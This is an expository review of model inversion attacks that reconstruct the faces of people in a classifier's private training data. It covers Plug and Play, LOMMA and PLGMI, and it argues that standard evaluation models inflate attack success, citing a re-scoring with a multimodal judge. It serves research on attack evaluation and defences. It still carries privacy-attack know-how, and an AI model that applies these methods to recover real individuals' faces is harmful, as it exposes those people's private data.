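arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is a list with 0.9999 in the chosen person's position and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a three-class classifier gives logits of 10, 2 and −2. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.97%, so cross-entropy can barely fall any further. But the first entry of u is only 10/14, or 0.71, far from 0.9999, so the optimizer can still reduce the Poincaré loss.

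*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) reports the same fading gradients and proposes another replacement, a max-margin loss. In its comparison on a VGG16 classifier, the chosen person's logit rose steadily under the max-margin loss but levelled off under the other two losses.

Fading gradients may not be the whole explanation. The Plug and Play Attack uses Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so an evenly shrinking gradient has little effect on step size. The losses also have gradients that point in different directions, and may need different step sizes. Struppek and colleagues tried cross-entropy at three step sizes in their main comparison, and 0.01 worked best. Smith and colleagues later used an initial step size of 0.05 and a version of cross-entropy whose target probability is about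 105%. The derivative is then about p − 1.05, which never reaches zero. Against an undefended ResNet-152, this combination reached an attack accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 82.3% for the standard Poincaré set-up.

It is less clear whether all the additional successes are real. When Struppek and colleagues tried cross-entropy with step sizes of 0.05 and 0.1, many of the results became unrealistic, and one of their three misleading portraits came from a step size of 0.1. But false successes are unlikely to account for the entire gain, because the faces that Smith and colleagues obtained were also closer to the private photographs as measured by FaceNet, which was not trained to classify these 530 people. The average distance fell from 0.806 to 0.712.

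A better loss only moves the search further towards images that the target model scores highly for the person, whether or not a human would recognise the person in them.

### What the final selection removes

Struppek and colleagues removed or changed one part of the attack at a time to measure how much each part contributed. The target model was a ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub. The last column gives the average FaceNet distance to the closest private photograph.

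| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.95% | 0.720 |
| No random crops during the search | 92.48% | 0.734 |
| No selection of starting faces | 90.25% | 0.760 |
| No final selection | 80.46% | 0.820 |
| Realism score from a discriminator added | 79.43% | 0.814 |
| Cross-entropy instead of Poincaré loss | 76.02% | 0.888 |

The final selection adds 13.5 percentage points, while cropping during the search adds only 1.5. But the version without cropping still included the final selection, which may have removed many of the faces that cropping would have prevented.

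The selection keeps 50 of 200 faces. If attack accuracy is 80.46% for all 200 and 93.95% for the best 50, the evaluation model must have accepted about 76% of the 150 discarded faces. Some of these accepted faces were probably good likenesses, since the selection always discards 150 faces however good they are. Others may have been wrong faces that the evaluation model failed to reject. How many there were of each cannot be determined from the two scores.

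The gain of 13.5 points also does not show that the selected faces are better likenesses. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial images that transfer to other networks usually survive random crops, while those that exploit one network's quirks usually do not. If the same is true of generated faces, selecting for stability under crops removes the false positives that the evaluation model would have rejected and keeps the ones it would accept. Attack accuracy would then rise even if the share of true likenesses did not.

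The FaceNet distances are better evidence that the selection helps, because FaceNet was trained on a different collection of photographs. Struppek and colleagues compare the distances with 0.63, the average between two real photographs of the same person in FaceScrub, and take the small gap as a sign of success. But the comparison is too favourable, because they measured each reconstruction's distance to the closest private photograph, whereas 0.63 is an average over all pairs. The distance from a real photograph to the closest other photograph of the same person would be smaller than 0.63 on average.

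The researchers inspected examples by eye but did not run a study asking people whether reconstructions showed the right person. In their conclusion, they call for metrics "that include a human factor". Ho and colleagues later re-scored reconstructions from this attack and found far fewer successes than the evaluation model had indicated.

### How a realistic face can still be the wrong one

Struppek and colleagues point out that a target model needs to learn only the features that distinguish a person from the other people it classifies. It can ignore the person's other features, and an attack cannot recover features the model never learned.

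As a rough illustration, suppose the target model relies only on ten yes-or-no features, such as glasses, a beard or a high hairline, each of which divides the population in half independently of the others. These features have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give each of 530 people a different one. Yet among a million different faces that the generator can produce, about 980 would have person 12's combination. The target model would give all of them the same score, so the score would not guide the search toward the one that looks like person 12.

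The calculation shows that a false positive doesn't have to contain any hidden pattern, although a real classifier uses far more than ten features and they are not independent. Every feature that the target model uses can be correct and the face can still belong to somebody else. Such a reconstruction still leaks some information, perhaps that person 12 has glasses and a beard. Struppek and colleagues would count this as partial success, because they want reconstructions to share characteristic features with the person and only "ideally" to reveal who it is. A human judge asked whether two pictures show the same person would count it as a failure.

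The same evaluation model also classified many faces from a generator with a much narrower range as the target. Struppek and colleagues repeated the attack with a StyleGAN2 trained on MetFaces, which contains 1,336 faces from works of art. Attack accuracy against the ResNeSt-101 was still 75.04%, although the average FaceNet distance rose to 0.979. They report that the attack revealed characteristic features of some people but not others, and they suspect that the art collection lacks the necessary variety. If the generator could not produce the right features, some of the 75% may be faces that were only close enough to the target for both classifiers to label them as that person.

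### What the generator filters out of the gradient

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why searching through a generator works better than searching over pixels. The images a generator can produce form a surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of all possible images, and the attack can move only along this surface.

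Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Let J be the generator's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when each latent number changes. The chain rule gives the gradient for the latent vector as Jᵀg. After a small step of size η against that gradient, the image changes by approximately

−η · J Jᵀ g

Multiplying g by J Jᵀ removes every part of g that the generator cannot produce by a small change to its latent input. For example, a generator with one latent number might brighten the first two pixels of a three-pixel image equally and leave the third unchanged, so that J is (1, 1, 0). If the pixel gradient g is (3, 1, 5), Jᵀg is 3 + 1 = 4, and the image changes by −η · (4, 4, 0). The largest entry of the gradient, the 5 for the third pixel, has no effect, and neither does the difference between the first two entries.

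Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies along the surface. Their alignment score divides the length of the part along the surface by the length of the whole gradient. In the example, the part along the surface is (2, 2, 0), so the score is about 0.48. A random gradient would score about √(k/d) on average, where k is the number of latent dimensions and d is the number of pixel values. For StyleGAN2 with 512 latent dimensions and a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels, that is √(512/150,528), or about 0.058.

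Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly above this level, and their scores stayed low as the target model's confidence rose. Nearly all of the pixel gradient therefore points off the surface, which helps explain why pixel-level attacks on deep networks produce meaningless patterns.

The part that remains after the projection is hardly larger than what would remain of pure noise, so its size doesn't support Peng and colleagues' description of the projection as removing noise and keeping the informative directions. The projection guarantees only that each step leads to another image the generator can make. It allows a step towards a different realistic person just as much as a step towards person 12. Smith and colleagues also warn that a generated face can still contain features that help a classifier predict the identity but mean nothing to people.

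If well-aligned gradients carry more real information, models with such gradients should be easier to invert. To test this, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a face classifier so that its gradients lay closer to the surface of natural images:

| Alignment score in training | Accuracy on real photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary model) | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
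| 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Attack accuracy rises by about three points and then falls by eleven. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's lower accuracy on real photographs. This is plausible, but the initial gain is small and they ran only one attack per model. Smith and colleagues later tested how well alignment predicts attack accuracy across 48 target models. By a measure similar to R², alignment explained about 24% of the variation among the models used to fit the relationship and 9% among the others.

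Averaging the gradient had a larger effect. At each step, Peng and colleagues computed the gradient for 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the image and used the average instead of the gradient for a single image. Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, this raised the attack accuracy of the Plug and Play Attack from 81.5% to 93.8% and lowered the FaceNet distance from 0.797 to 0.691. Averaging over copies with random noise raised attack accuracy only to 83.8%.

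They had left out the final selection, so averaging during the search achieved about as much as selecting afterwards had for Struppek and colleagues. The average keeps whatever raises the score in all 50 copies, which could be the person's real features or a false pattern stable enough to transfer. The same doubt applies to the selection.

### Overfitting to the target model

*Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran et al., 2023) treats misleading reconstructions as a form of overfitting. A classifier overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data. In this account, a reconstruction overfits when it adapts to accidental details of the target model's weights instead of the person's features.

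They looked for such cases among 1,500 reconstructions that the attack of Chen and colleagues had produced against a target model called IR152. They ran the images through a VGG16 that was trained on the same people but not used in the attack. For 26.7% of the images, the loss was low on IR152 and high on the VGG16.

An attacker could not use this check, because training the VGG16 requires the private photographs. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore run public faces through the target model and train three networks of other designs to reproduce its outputs, a technique known as distillation. The attack then minimises the average loss over all four models. They call this model augmentation.

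The second part of their method, logit maximisation, replaces cross-entropy with

−p · w_y + λ‖p − p_reg‖²

Here p stands for the features in the target model's second-to-last layer, and w_y for the weights that turn those features into the chosen person's logit. The second term keeps the features close to p_reg, a reference estimated from public faces. Without this term, the attack could raise the logit just by making the features larger.

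Logit maximisation replaces cross-entropy because cross-entropy rewards two different changes equally. Suppose that person 12 has a logit of 5 and the other 529 people have logits of 0, which gives person 12 a probability of 22%. Raising person 12's logit to 10 increases the probability to 97.7%. Lowering everyone else's to −5 has the same effect, but it may only make the face less like the other people. Logit maximisation rewards only the increase in person 12's own logit.

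The combined method is known as LOMMA. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues added it to two older attacks on IR152 and measured attack accuracy with the usual kind of evaluation model:

| Original attack | Unchanged | Logit maximisation | Model augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30.6% | 78.5% | 61.2% | 82.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 80.5% | 92.5% | 84.7% | 92.9% |

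In Chen and colleagues' attack, almost all of the gain comes from the new loss. Model augmentation alone adds only 4.2 points, although the VGG16 test had suggested that over a quarter of the reconstructions were overfitted. Either the distilled models corrected few of these cases, or many of them already counted as successes under the evaluation model. The second explanation must be at least partly right if the two sets of images are comparable, because only 19.5% of the original reconstructions failed under the evaluation model.

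The higher scores did not always come with more realistic images. Logit maximisation worsened the FID from 28.1 to 39.0 (lower is better) for Chen and colleagues' attack, but improved it from 57.1 to 48.9 for Zhang and colleagues' attack.

### True features or transferable ones

Every accurate classifier should give a true likeness of person 12 a high score for that person, so a face that only one of them accepts is suspicious. Optimising against several models makes such faces less likely, but a face that they all accept may still not be a true likeness.

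The distilled models are not independent of the target model, because they were trained without photographs of person 12 and learned about that person only from the target model's outputs on public faces. If the target model assigns strangers with a certain hairline and glasses to person 12, the distilled models learn to do the same. Because they have different designs and weights, they probably do not share the target model's accidental quirks. Averaging over them should therefore remove those quirks but preserve the target model's systematic mistakes.

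The number and type of distilled models also affect attack accuracy. Chen and colleagues' method gained only 0.7 points with one EfficientNet and 5.3 with four. Three DenseNets raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, twice as much as three EfficientNets. These differences could mean that a more varied set of models recovers more of the person's features, or that the resulting false positives transfer better.

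Optimising against several networks can also produce fooling images that transfer, as it did for the evolved patterns of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. The fooling images that Dujmović and colleagues tested show that many networks can agree on a label that people rarely choose. Those images were abstract patterns, so the result may not apply to faces.

If LOMMA makes wrong faces more likely to transfer to the evaluation model, that model's false-positive rate rises, and so does measured attack accuracy, even if the attack produces no more true likenesses.

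LOMMA may also increase the share of true likenesses, so part of the rise in attack accuracy may be real. Separating the two effects requires identifying the wrong faces without a classifier trained on the same people, then counting how many the evaluation model accepts.

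## A control experiment on whether false successes carry over to the evaluator

Ho and colleagues measured how often the evaluation model accepts wrong faces. A multimodal judge, a general model that reads images and text, compared each reconstruction with real photographs of the intended person. The researchers then gave the reconstructions that the judge rejected to the evaluation model, which assigned about nine in ten of them to the intended person in one standard set-up. As a control, they tested it on photographs of strangers labelled with randomly chosen names, and it accepted fewer than one in a hundred. They conclude that many failed reconstructions are Type I adversarial examples that transfer from the target model to the evaluation model.

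### What the formal argument leaves open

The formal equivalence between failed reconstructions and Type I examples cannot establish this conclusion, because the shared condition does not depend on how an image was made. For example, the evaluation model assigned a few of the strangers' photographs in the experiment to the person they were labelled as. Each of these meets the condition when paired with a real photograph of that person, even though Ho and colleagues call the strangers' photographs free of Type I features because nobody optimised them.

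Ho and colleagues also point out that inversion attacks and Type I attacks both adjust an image to maximise the probability that a fixed model assigns to a class. This is a better argument, but it only gives a reason to expect Type I examples, since the same search can also find true likenesses. The evidence for transfer therefore has to come from the experiment.

### The design and the numbers

Ho and colleagues used the Plug and Play Attack on one target model, a ResNet-18 trained on the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub. They attacked the other, a VGG16 trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, with the pseudo-label-guided method that introduced the max-margin loss.

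The control used as many random photographs as there were rejected reconstructions. They came from FFHQ, the Flickr dataset StyleGAN2 was trained on, so they resembled the reconstructions in style. Each photograph was assigned a random FaceScrub name and counted as accepted if the evaluation model output that name.

| Evaluation model | People it can name | Rejected reconstructions accepted | Strangers' photographs accepted |
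|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 530 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| MaxViT | 530 | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| FaceNet112 | 1,000 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

Another version of the paper gives 90.09% for Inception-v3 and 99.49% for FaceNet112, which doesn't change the argument. MaxViT is a vision transformer, so its design differs more from the ResNet-18 than the convolutional Inception-v3 does, but it accepted almost three quarters of the rejected faces.

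In the supplement, Ho and colleagues repeat the comparison for other attacks and target models. The evaluation models accepted between 41.33% and 93.73% of the rejected reconstructions, and again 0.94% or 0.00% of the strangers. Two of the supplement's entries, 79.48% and 72.41%, seem to be copying errors, because they are the overall attack accuracies for those set-ups, and the paper's main results give false-positive rates of 77.16% and 70.13%.

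### Why the strangers could hardly pass

The low rates for strangers follow almost entirely from the random names. Let q_i be the share of control photographs that the evaluation model assigns to person i. If each photograph has a 1 in 530 chance of carrying any particular name, the expected share of matches is

q₁/530 + q₂/530 + … + q₅₃₀/530 = 1/530 ≈ 0.19%

because the shares add up to 1. The evaluation model's behaviour cancels out. Even a model that confidently mistook every stranger for some celebrity would accept only about 0.19% of them. For 1,000 names, the figure is 0.1%.

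MaxViT's 0.22% is almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Inception-v3's 0.94% is about five times the chance rate, perhaps because some names came up often in both the random draw and the model's outputs. The control does not measure how easily a stranger's face fools the evaluation model, because it could have given a high rate only if the names were related to the faces.

Inception-v3 still picked the intended name for 89% of the reconstructions, about 470 times the rate expected by chance. The images must therefore contain information about the intended person that the evaluation model responds to, and the attack got that information from the target model. It could be patterns that people do not notice, or visible features that are correct but do not together form the right face.

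The judge may also have wrongly rejected some faces that were good likenesses. In a smaller sample from ten set-ups, Ho and colleagues had people decide which reconstructions had failed, and the standard evaluation accepted 43.70% of those failures. This figure is not directly comparable with the 89% because the mix of attacks was different, but it is also far above chance.

### How invisible patterns could transfer

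Ilyas and colleagues give the best evidence that two networks can pick up the same invisible patterns. In the strictest version of their relabelling experiment, they perturbed every image in CIFAR-10 slightly towards the next class and labelled it as that class. They then trained a new network on these images, so every image it learned as class 4 looked like class 3 to a person. The network still labelled 43.7% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the new labels were chosen at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%.

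They also repeated the experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. Accuracy in the strict version fell from 43.7% to 5.8%. The new network gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the test images, so it had mostly learned what the images visibly showed. The original 43.7% must therefore have come from something that ordinary networks use and adversarially trained ones largely do not.

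To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial images made against the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled images. The pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network output the intended wrong class. This stricter criterion is the relevant one for inversion, where the evaluation model has to output one particular name. But five designs are a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

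A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then shift one feature by making small changes to many others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents experiments supporting this idea and notes that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) applies the idea to transfer. Suppose that one network represents feature i by the direction v_i, and another network uses the same directions after a rotation Q. The best attack depends only on products between directions, and a rotation leaves these unchanged:

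(Qv_i) · (Qv_k − Qv_j) = v_i · (v_k − v_j)

The two networks therefore have the same weak points, even though their internal numbers differ. In toy networks trained from different random seeds, attacks transferred 98% of the time when all the features in the data were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were independent. Correlations in the data apparently lead separately trained networks to the same arrangement. This explanation, like that of Ilyas and colleagues, predicts more transfer between models trained on the same photographs.

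### How much transfer to expect

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured what two models need to have in common for adversarial examples to transfer between them. They trained 60 networks to distinguish manipulated faces from real ones, one for each combination of six designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector until it classified nearly all of them as real, and tested the perturbed images on the other 59.

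The experiment used two attacks, one of which was AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods. The other optimises each image over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies, much as the Plug and Play Attack optimises over random crops. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often an attack transferred when two detectors shared a property, with the other properties held fixed.

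| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Pretraining and training data mattered most for the attack with random transformations. In inversion research, the evaluation and target models share training data, and in the high-resolution experiments of Ho and colleagues, both apparently started from ImageNet weights.

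The CelebA results also hint at an effect of pretraining. The target designs IR152 and FaceNet64 started from face recognition weights, as the evaluation model FaceNet112 apparently did, while VGG16 started from ImageNet weights. VGG16 had the lowest false-positive rate in three of four comparisons. For example, when the attack of Chen and colleagues used a generator trained on FFHQ, FaceNet112 accepted 41.3% of the rejected reconstructions for VGG16, 51.0% for IR152 and 52.2% for FaceNet64.

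But transfer between the deepfake detectors was low overall. Averaged over all pairs, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.2% of images and the other attack on 19.5%. Even for pairs with the same training data, the other attack averaged only 21% to 37%. Mamede and colleagues reached 64.5% by counting an image as a success if either attack on any of several source detectors worked, but an inversion attack normally has one target model.

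These rates are well below 89%, even though a detector has only two possible answers and an inversion attack has to get one particular name out of 530. One possible reason is that the attacks on detectors could change each pixel by at most 8/255, while an inversion attack can produce any face. Another is that something besides invisible patterns helps the evaluation model pick the intended name.

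Visible features may transfer best. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to alter meaningful parts of an object, and argues that these changes fool many other networks because they all use such features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer between ordinarily trained classifiers and stronger transfer among adversarially trained ones. A high transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that the features responsible are invisible.

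### Whether a rough likeness would be enough

The control faces were unrelated to the people they were labelled as, while the reconstructions came from a search for those people's faces. Even rejected reconstructions probably have the right sex, age or hair colour more often than a random stranger does. Part of the gap may therefore come from a real but coarse likeness.

The evaluation model makes this more likely because its output is always one of 530 names, with no "none of them" option. It can therefore give a badly fitting name high confidence, as long as the other names fit much worse.

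However, sex, age and hair alone could not produce an acceptance rate of 89%. Suppose a reconstruction has the right sex, age group (out of three) and hair colour (out of four), and people are spread evenly over the 24 combinations. About 22 of the 530 people would then fit. If the evaluation model chose among them at random, it would pick the intended person 4.5% of the time, which is 24 times the chance rate.

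Four or five more yes-or-no features, such as thick eyebrows or a narrow nose, would reduce the choice to about one person. The result could therefore be explained without any invisible pattern, by a moderately detailed likeness that still clearly shows someone else.

The acceptance rates for good reconstructions are some evidence against this explanation. For an undefended ResNet-101, Inception-v3 accepted 89.6% of the reconstructions that the judge accepted and 82.7% of those that the judge rejected. If the evaluation model relied on visible likeness, the difference should arguably be larger. But if nearly all reconstructions have enough correct features to single out one name, both rates would be high anyway.

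Ho and colleagues also looked at target models trained with defences against inversion:

| ResNet-101 target model | Accepted among rejected reconstructions | Accepted among good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| Some skip connections removed (RoLSS) | 40.7% | 54.9% |
| Skip connections removed in a second training stage (TTS) | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Early layers frozen (TL) | 31.3% | 42.9% |
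| Negative label smoothing (LS) | 14.9% | 30.7% |

Earlier research found that skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of a network's layers, make adversarial examples transfer better. Freezing the early layers keeps them from learning features of the private photographs. Ho and colleagues therefore attribute the lower false-positive rates to weaker transfer.

However, the evaluation model also rejected many more of the good reconstructions. Ho and colleagues suggest that these differ more from the photographs it was trained on. Alternatively, the model may have relied on features the judge does not use when classifying both good and bad reconstructions, and the defences may keep those features out of the images. This would support the transfer explanation. But the defences may also make all the reconstructions worse, including those the judge still accepts, which would produce much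 the same table.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a standard evaluation model may both respond to meaningless features and miss facial structure that people can see.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to run the strangers' photographs through the evaluation model and count how often it gives any celebrity a probability above, say, 90%. This count could be high, unlike the share of matches with random names, and it would show how much of the model's confidence comes only from being forced to choose a celebrity.

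A control with natural lookalikes would test the role of resemblance. For each celebrity, researchers could search FFHQ for the most similar faces, using a network that was not trained to identify these 530 people, such as FaceNet. They could then compare lookalikes with rejected reconstructions at the same distance from the real person. If the evaluation model accepted 85% of the lookalikes, resemblance and forced choice would explain nearly all of the carryover. If it accepted 10%, most of the remaining gap would come from something that the search or the generator adds.

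A researcher could use randomly generated faces to separate the effect of the generator's artefacts from the effect of the target model. StyleGAN2 could produce the faces, and the researcher could pick ones that match the rejected reconstructions in sex, age, hair and other attributes. These faces would contain the generator's artefacts but no influence from the target model.

In the Plug and Play Attack, Struppek and colleagues select 200 starting faces per person by the target model's score before any optimisation. These faces are an intermediate case, and scoring the wrong faces among them would show how much selection achieves without optimisation. They could not replace the attribute-matched faces as a control, because selection is itself a weak search against the target model.

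People could also take the evaluation model's test. They would see a rejected reconstruction next to photographs of five celebrities of the same sex and similar age and hair, including the intended person, and pick the closest match. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. If people stayed near that level while the evaluation model usually picked the intended person from the same five, the model would have to be using something people do not see or do not treat as relevant. If people did well, the rejected faces would contain a visible likeness. Fredrikson and colleagues used a similar line-up, but they chose the other faces at random and let participants answer that none matched.

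None of this requires new attacks, because Ho and colleagues published their reconstructions.

### The same suspicion in text-to-image generation

Researchers who generate images from captions have run into a similar problem and checked it with human ratings. *GLIDE* (Nichol and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. It compares two ways of making the picture fit the caption. CLIP guidance uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, and shifts the picture at each step in the direction that raises this score. Classifier-free guidance needs no second network. The model predicts the noise once with the caption and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

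guided prediction = prediction without caption + s · (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

The number s determines how strongly the caption influences the result.

Nichol and colleagues found that CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did at similar image quality (measured by FID). They suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than matching the captions better. They had trained the guiding network to handle noisy images, but with the same objective as the original CLIP.

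To test this, they showed people pairs of images and asked which one looked more realistic or matched the caption better. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The table shows how many points each method gained over pictures made without guidance:

| Method | Gain in realism | Gain in match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 171.3 | 217.1 |
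| CLIP guidance | 15.4 | 135.5 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 81.6-point difference in the last column means that people would prefer classifier-free guidance about 62% of the time. Their ranking of the two methods is the reverse of the CLIP ranking. This fits the suspicion but does not prove it, because CLIP might also reward visible properties that matter less to people.

CLIP guidance still beat no guidance by 135.5 Elo points on matching the caption, so people would prefer its images about 69% of the time. The guidance did improve the images, but by less than the CLIP score suggested.

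## Re-scoring 27 inversion attacks with a multimodal model as judge

The standard evaluation model must always assign an image to someone on its list. Ho and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 2.0, a multimodal model from Google that can reject a match, and re-scored 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. The success rate of the Plug and Play Attack on a ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 28%.

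### One question and four photographs

The judge sees each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the intended person, with a question in the picture asking whether they show the same individual. The accompanying text describes the judge as an expert in face recognition, tells it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and permits only "yes" or "no". Each "yes" counts as a success.

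*Uncovering the Limitations of Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used Mechanical Turk workers as judges and gave them up to 60 seconds for each comparison. In the Plug and Play set-up, an ensemble of three evaluation models accepted 71.69% of the faces that these workers rejected, compared with 89.04% for the usual single model, so adding more classifiers of the same kind did not solve the problem.

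To choose a judge, Ho and colleagues tested several multimodal models on pairs of real photographs. Gemini 2.0 answered "yes" to 93.84% of the pairs that showed the same person and "no" to 95.59% of the pairs that showed different people. It never refused to answer, which matters because a refusal can't be scored as a success or a failure.

These error rates are low, but FaceScrub and CelebA contain only celebrities. Gemini was probably trained on many photographs of them, and it might do worse on private individuals. Unlike the evaluation model, it compares the reconstruction only with the intended person, so a bland face that vaguely resembles dozens of people could pass for each of them.

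Scoring 71,880 reconstructions with this method cost only about $21. Ho and colleagues ran the judge three times on each of 21 set-ups, and the standard deviation of its score never exceeded 1.2 percentage points. The scores are therefore repeatable, but the judge can still make the same errors in every run.

### Large drops for most attacks

The size of the drop varies widely. In the table below, PLGMI is the pseudo-label-guided attack, and IF-GMI is an attack that also uses the generator's internal features. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, animals and plants.

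| Attack | Accepted by the evaluation model | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play on a ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| PLGMI on a VGG16, CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| IF-GMI on a ResNet-18, FaceScrub, with a generator of painted faces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| Attack on CIFAR-100 | 66% | 45% |

The CIFAR-100 result suggests that the problem is not limited to faces.

The judge gave a lower score than the evaluation model in all 21 repeated set-ups. In 14 of them, it accepted fewer than 60% of the reconstructions. The other seven all used a generator trained on CelebA to reconstruct other people from the same dataset. One of these, LOMMA on a VGG16, averaged 80.73%, slightly above the 80% ceiling that Ho and colleagues give on their project page.

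An attack can produce false successes without access to the target model's probabilities. BREP-MI uses only the label the target model outputs. The judge accepted 72.91% of its reconstructions, and the evaluation model accepted 79.01% of those the judge rejected.

### Why the published score cannot be corrected afterwards

For the Plug and Play Attack on the ResNet-18, the judge's answers give a success rate p of 28.37%. The evaluation model accepted 94.58% of the faces that the judge accepted (TPR) and 90.09% of those that it rejected (FPR). If we treat the judge as the oracle, the formula A = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR becomes

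0.2837 · 0.9458 + 0.7163 · 0.9009 = 0.268 + 0.645 ≈ 0.914

The evaluation model counts about 914 of 1,000 reconstructions as successes. The judge classifies about 268 of those as successes and the other 645 as failures, so about 71% of the counted successes are false.

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and correct the scores in older papers:

p = (A − 0.9009) / (0.9458 − 0.9009) = (A − 0.9009) / 0.0449

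But dividing by 0.0449 multiplies any error in A by about 22. An attack accuracy of 90.4% would give a true success rate of 7%, and 93.4% would give 74%. A FaceScrub experiment has 4,240 reconstructions, so chance alone can easily move A by 0.8 points in either direction, which would move the estimate of p by about 18 points even if both error rates are right.

In practice, someone correcting an older paper would have to borrow the formula's error rates from another experiment, and these rates differ between target models. For example, the Plug and Play Attack has an attack accuracy of 84.69% on a ResNet-101. With the ResNet-18's error rates, the formula gives a true success rate of −120%, whereas the multimodal judge accepted about 28% of the attack's reconstructions.

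For PLGMI on CelebA, the evaluation model accepted 98.52% of the faces that the judge accepted and 99.33% of those that the judge rejected, averaged over three runs. With those rates, the formula would give a lower success rate when attack accuracy is higher.

A high false-positive rate can also come from unreliable judge labels rather than a fault in the evaluation model. If the judge had labeled the faces at random, the faces it accepted and those it rejected would be equally good on average, and the evaluation model would accept about 91% of both groups. TPR and FPR would then be nearly equal, as they are in the real data. Gemini's results on real photographs make this explanation implausible for its labels, but labels from a less reliable source would produce the same pattern.

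### Attacks and defences that change places

Inflated scores sometimes also put the attacks in the wrong order. When PLGMI and LOMMA attacked a VGG16 using a generator trained on FFHQ, the evaluation model scored PLGMI higher, at 88.67% against 63.07%, but the judge scored LOMMA higher, at 56.09% against 48.59%. The order reversed in the same way with a generator trained on CelebA.

The judge's scores also suggest that LOMMA both recovers more true likenesses than Chen and colleagues' attack and produces false ones that transfer better. Ho and colleagues scored the two attacks on the same six combinations of target model and generator, and the attack accuracies suggest that this LOMMA is the version built on Chen and colleagues' attack. LOMMA's score from the judge was 9 to 17 points higher, and the evaluation model's false-positive rate was 10 to 27 points higher for LOMMA.

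How much each effect contributes to attack accuracy is easiest to see in one case, the attack on IR152 with a generator trained on FFHQ:

| | Chen and colleagues' attack | LOMMA |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge (p) | 36.96% | 45.60% |
| Good faces accepted by the evaluation model (TPR) | 55.58% | 78.16% |
| Bad faces accepted by the evaluation model (FPR) | 50.24% | 77.37% |
| Attack accuracy (A) | 52.20% | 77.73% |

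The real improvement in p, almost nine points, would on its own have raised attack accuracy by only 0.0864 · 0.0534, or about half a percentage point. Nearly all of the 25-point rise comes from the evaluation model accepting more faces of both kinds.

The ranking of defences also changes. The next table compares the undefended ResNet-101 with its four defended versions (TL-DMI is the one with frozen early layers). The judge's scores for the defended models are approximate because they are calculated by working backwards through the formula. This calculation is reasonable here because TPR and FPR come from the same reconstructions as A and differ by at least 11 points.

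| Target model | Accuracy on real photographs | Accepted by the evaluation model | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.86% | 84.69% | 28% |
| RoLSS | 92.98% | 43.39% | about 19% |
| TTS | 94.16% | 42.52% | about 18% |
| TL-DMI | 92.51% | 34.17% | about 25% |
| LS | 92.21% | 16.56% | about 11% |

When the evaluation model scores the attacks, TL-DMI protects people better than RoLSS and TTS do, and cuts the attack's success by more than half. It is the weakest of the four defences when the multimodal model is the judge, and hardly protects anyone. TTS lowers the judge's score more and loses less accuracy on real photographs. A company that chose its defence by attack accuracy could easily pick the wrong one.

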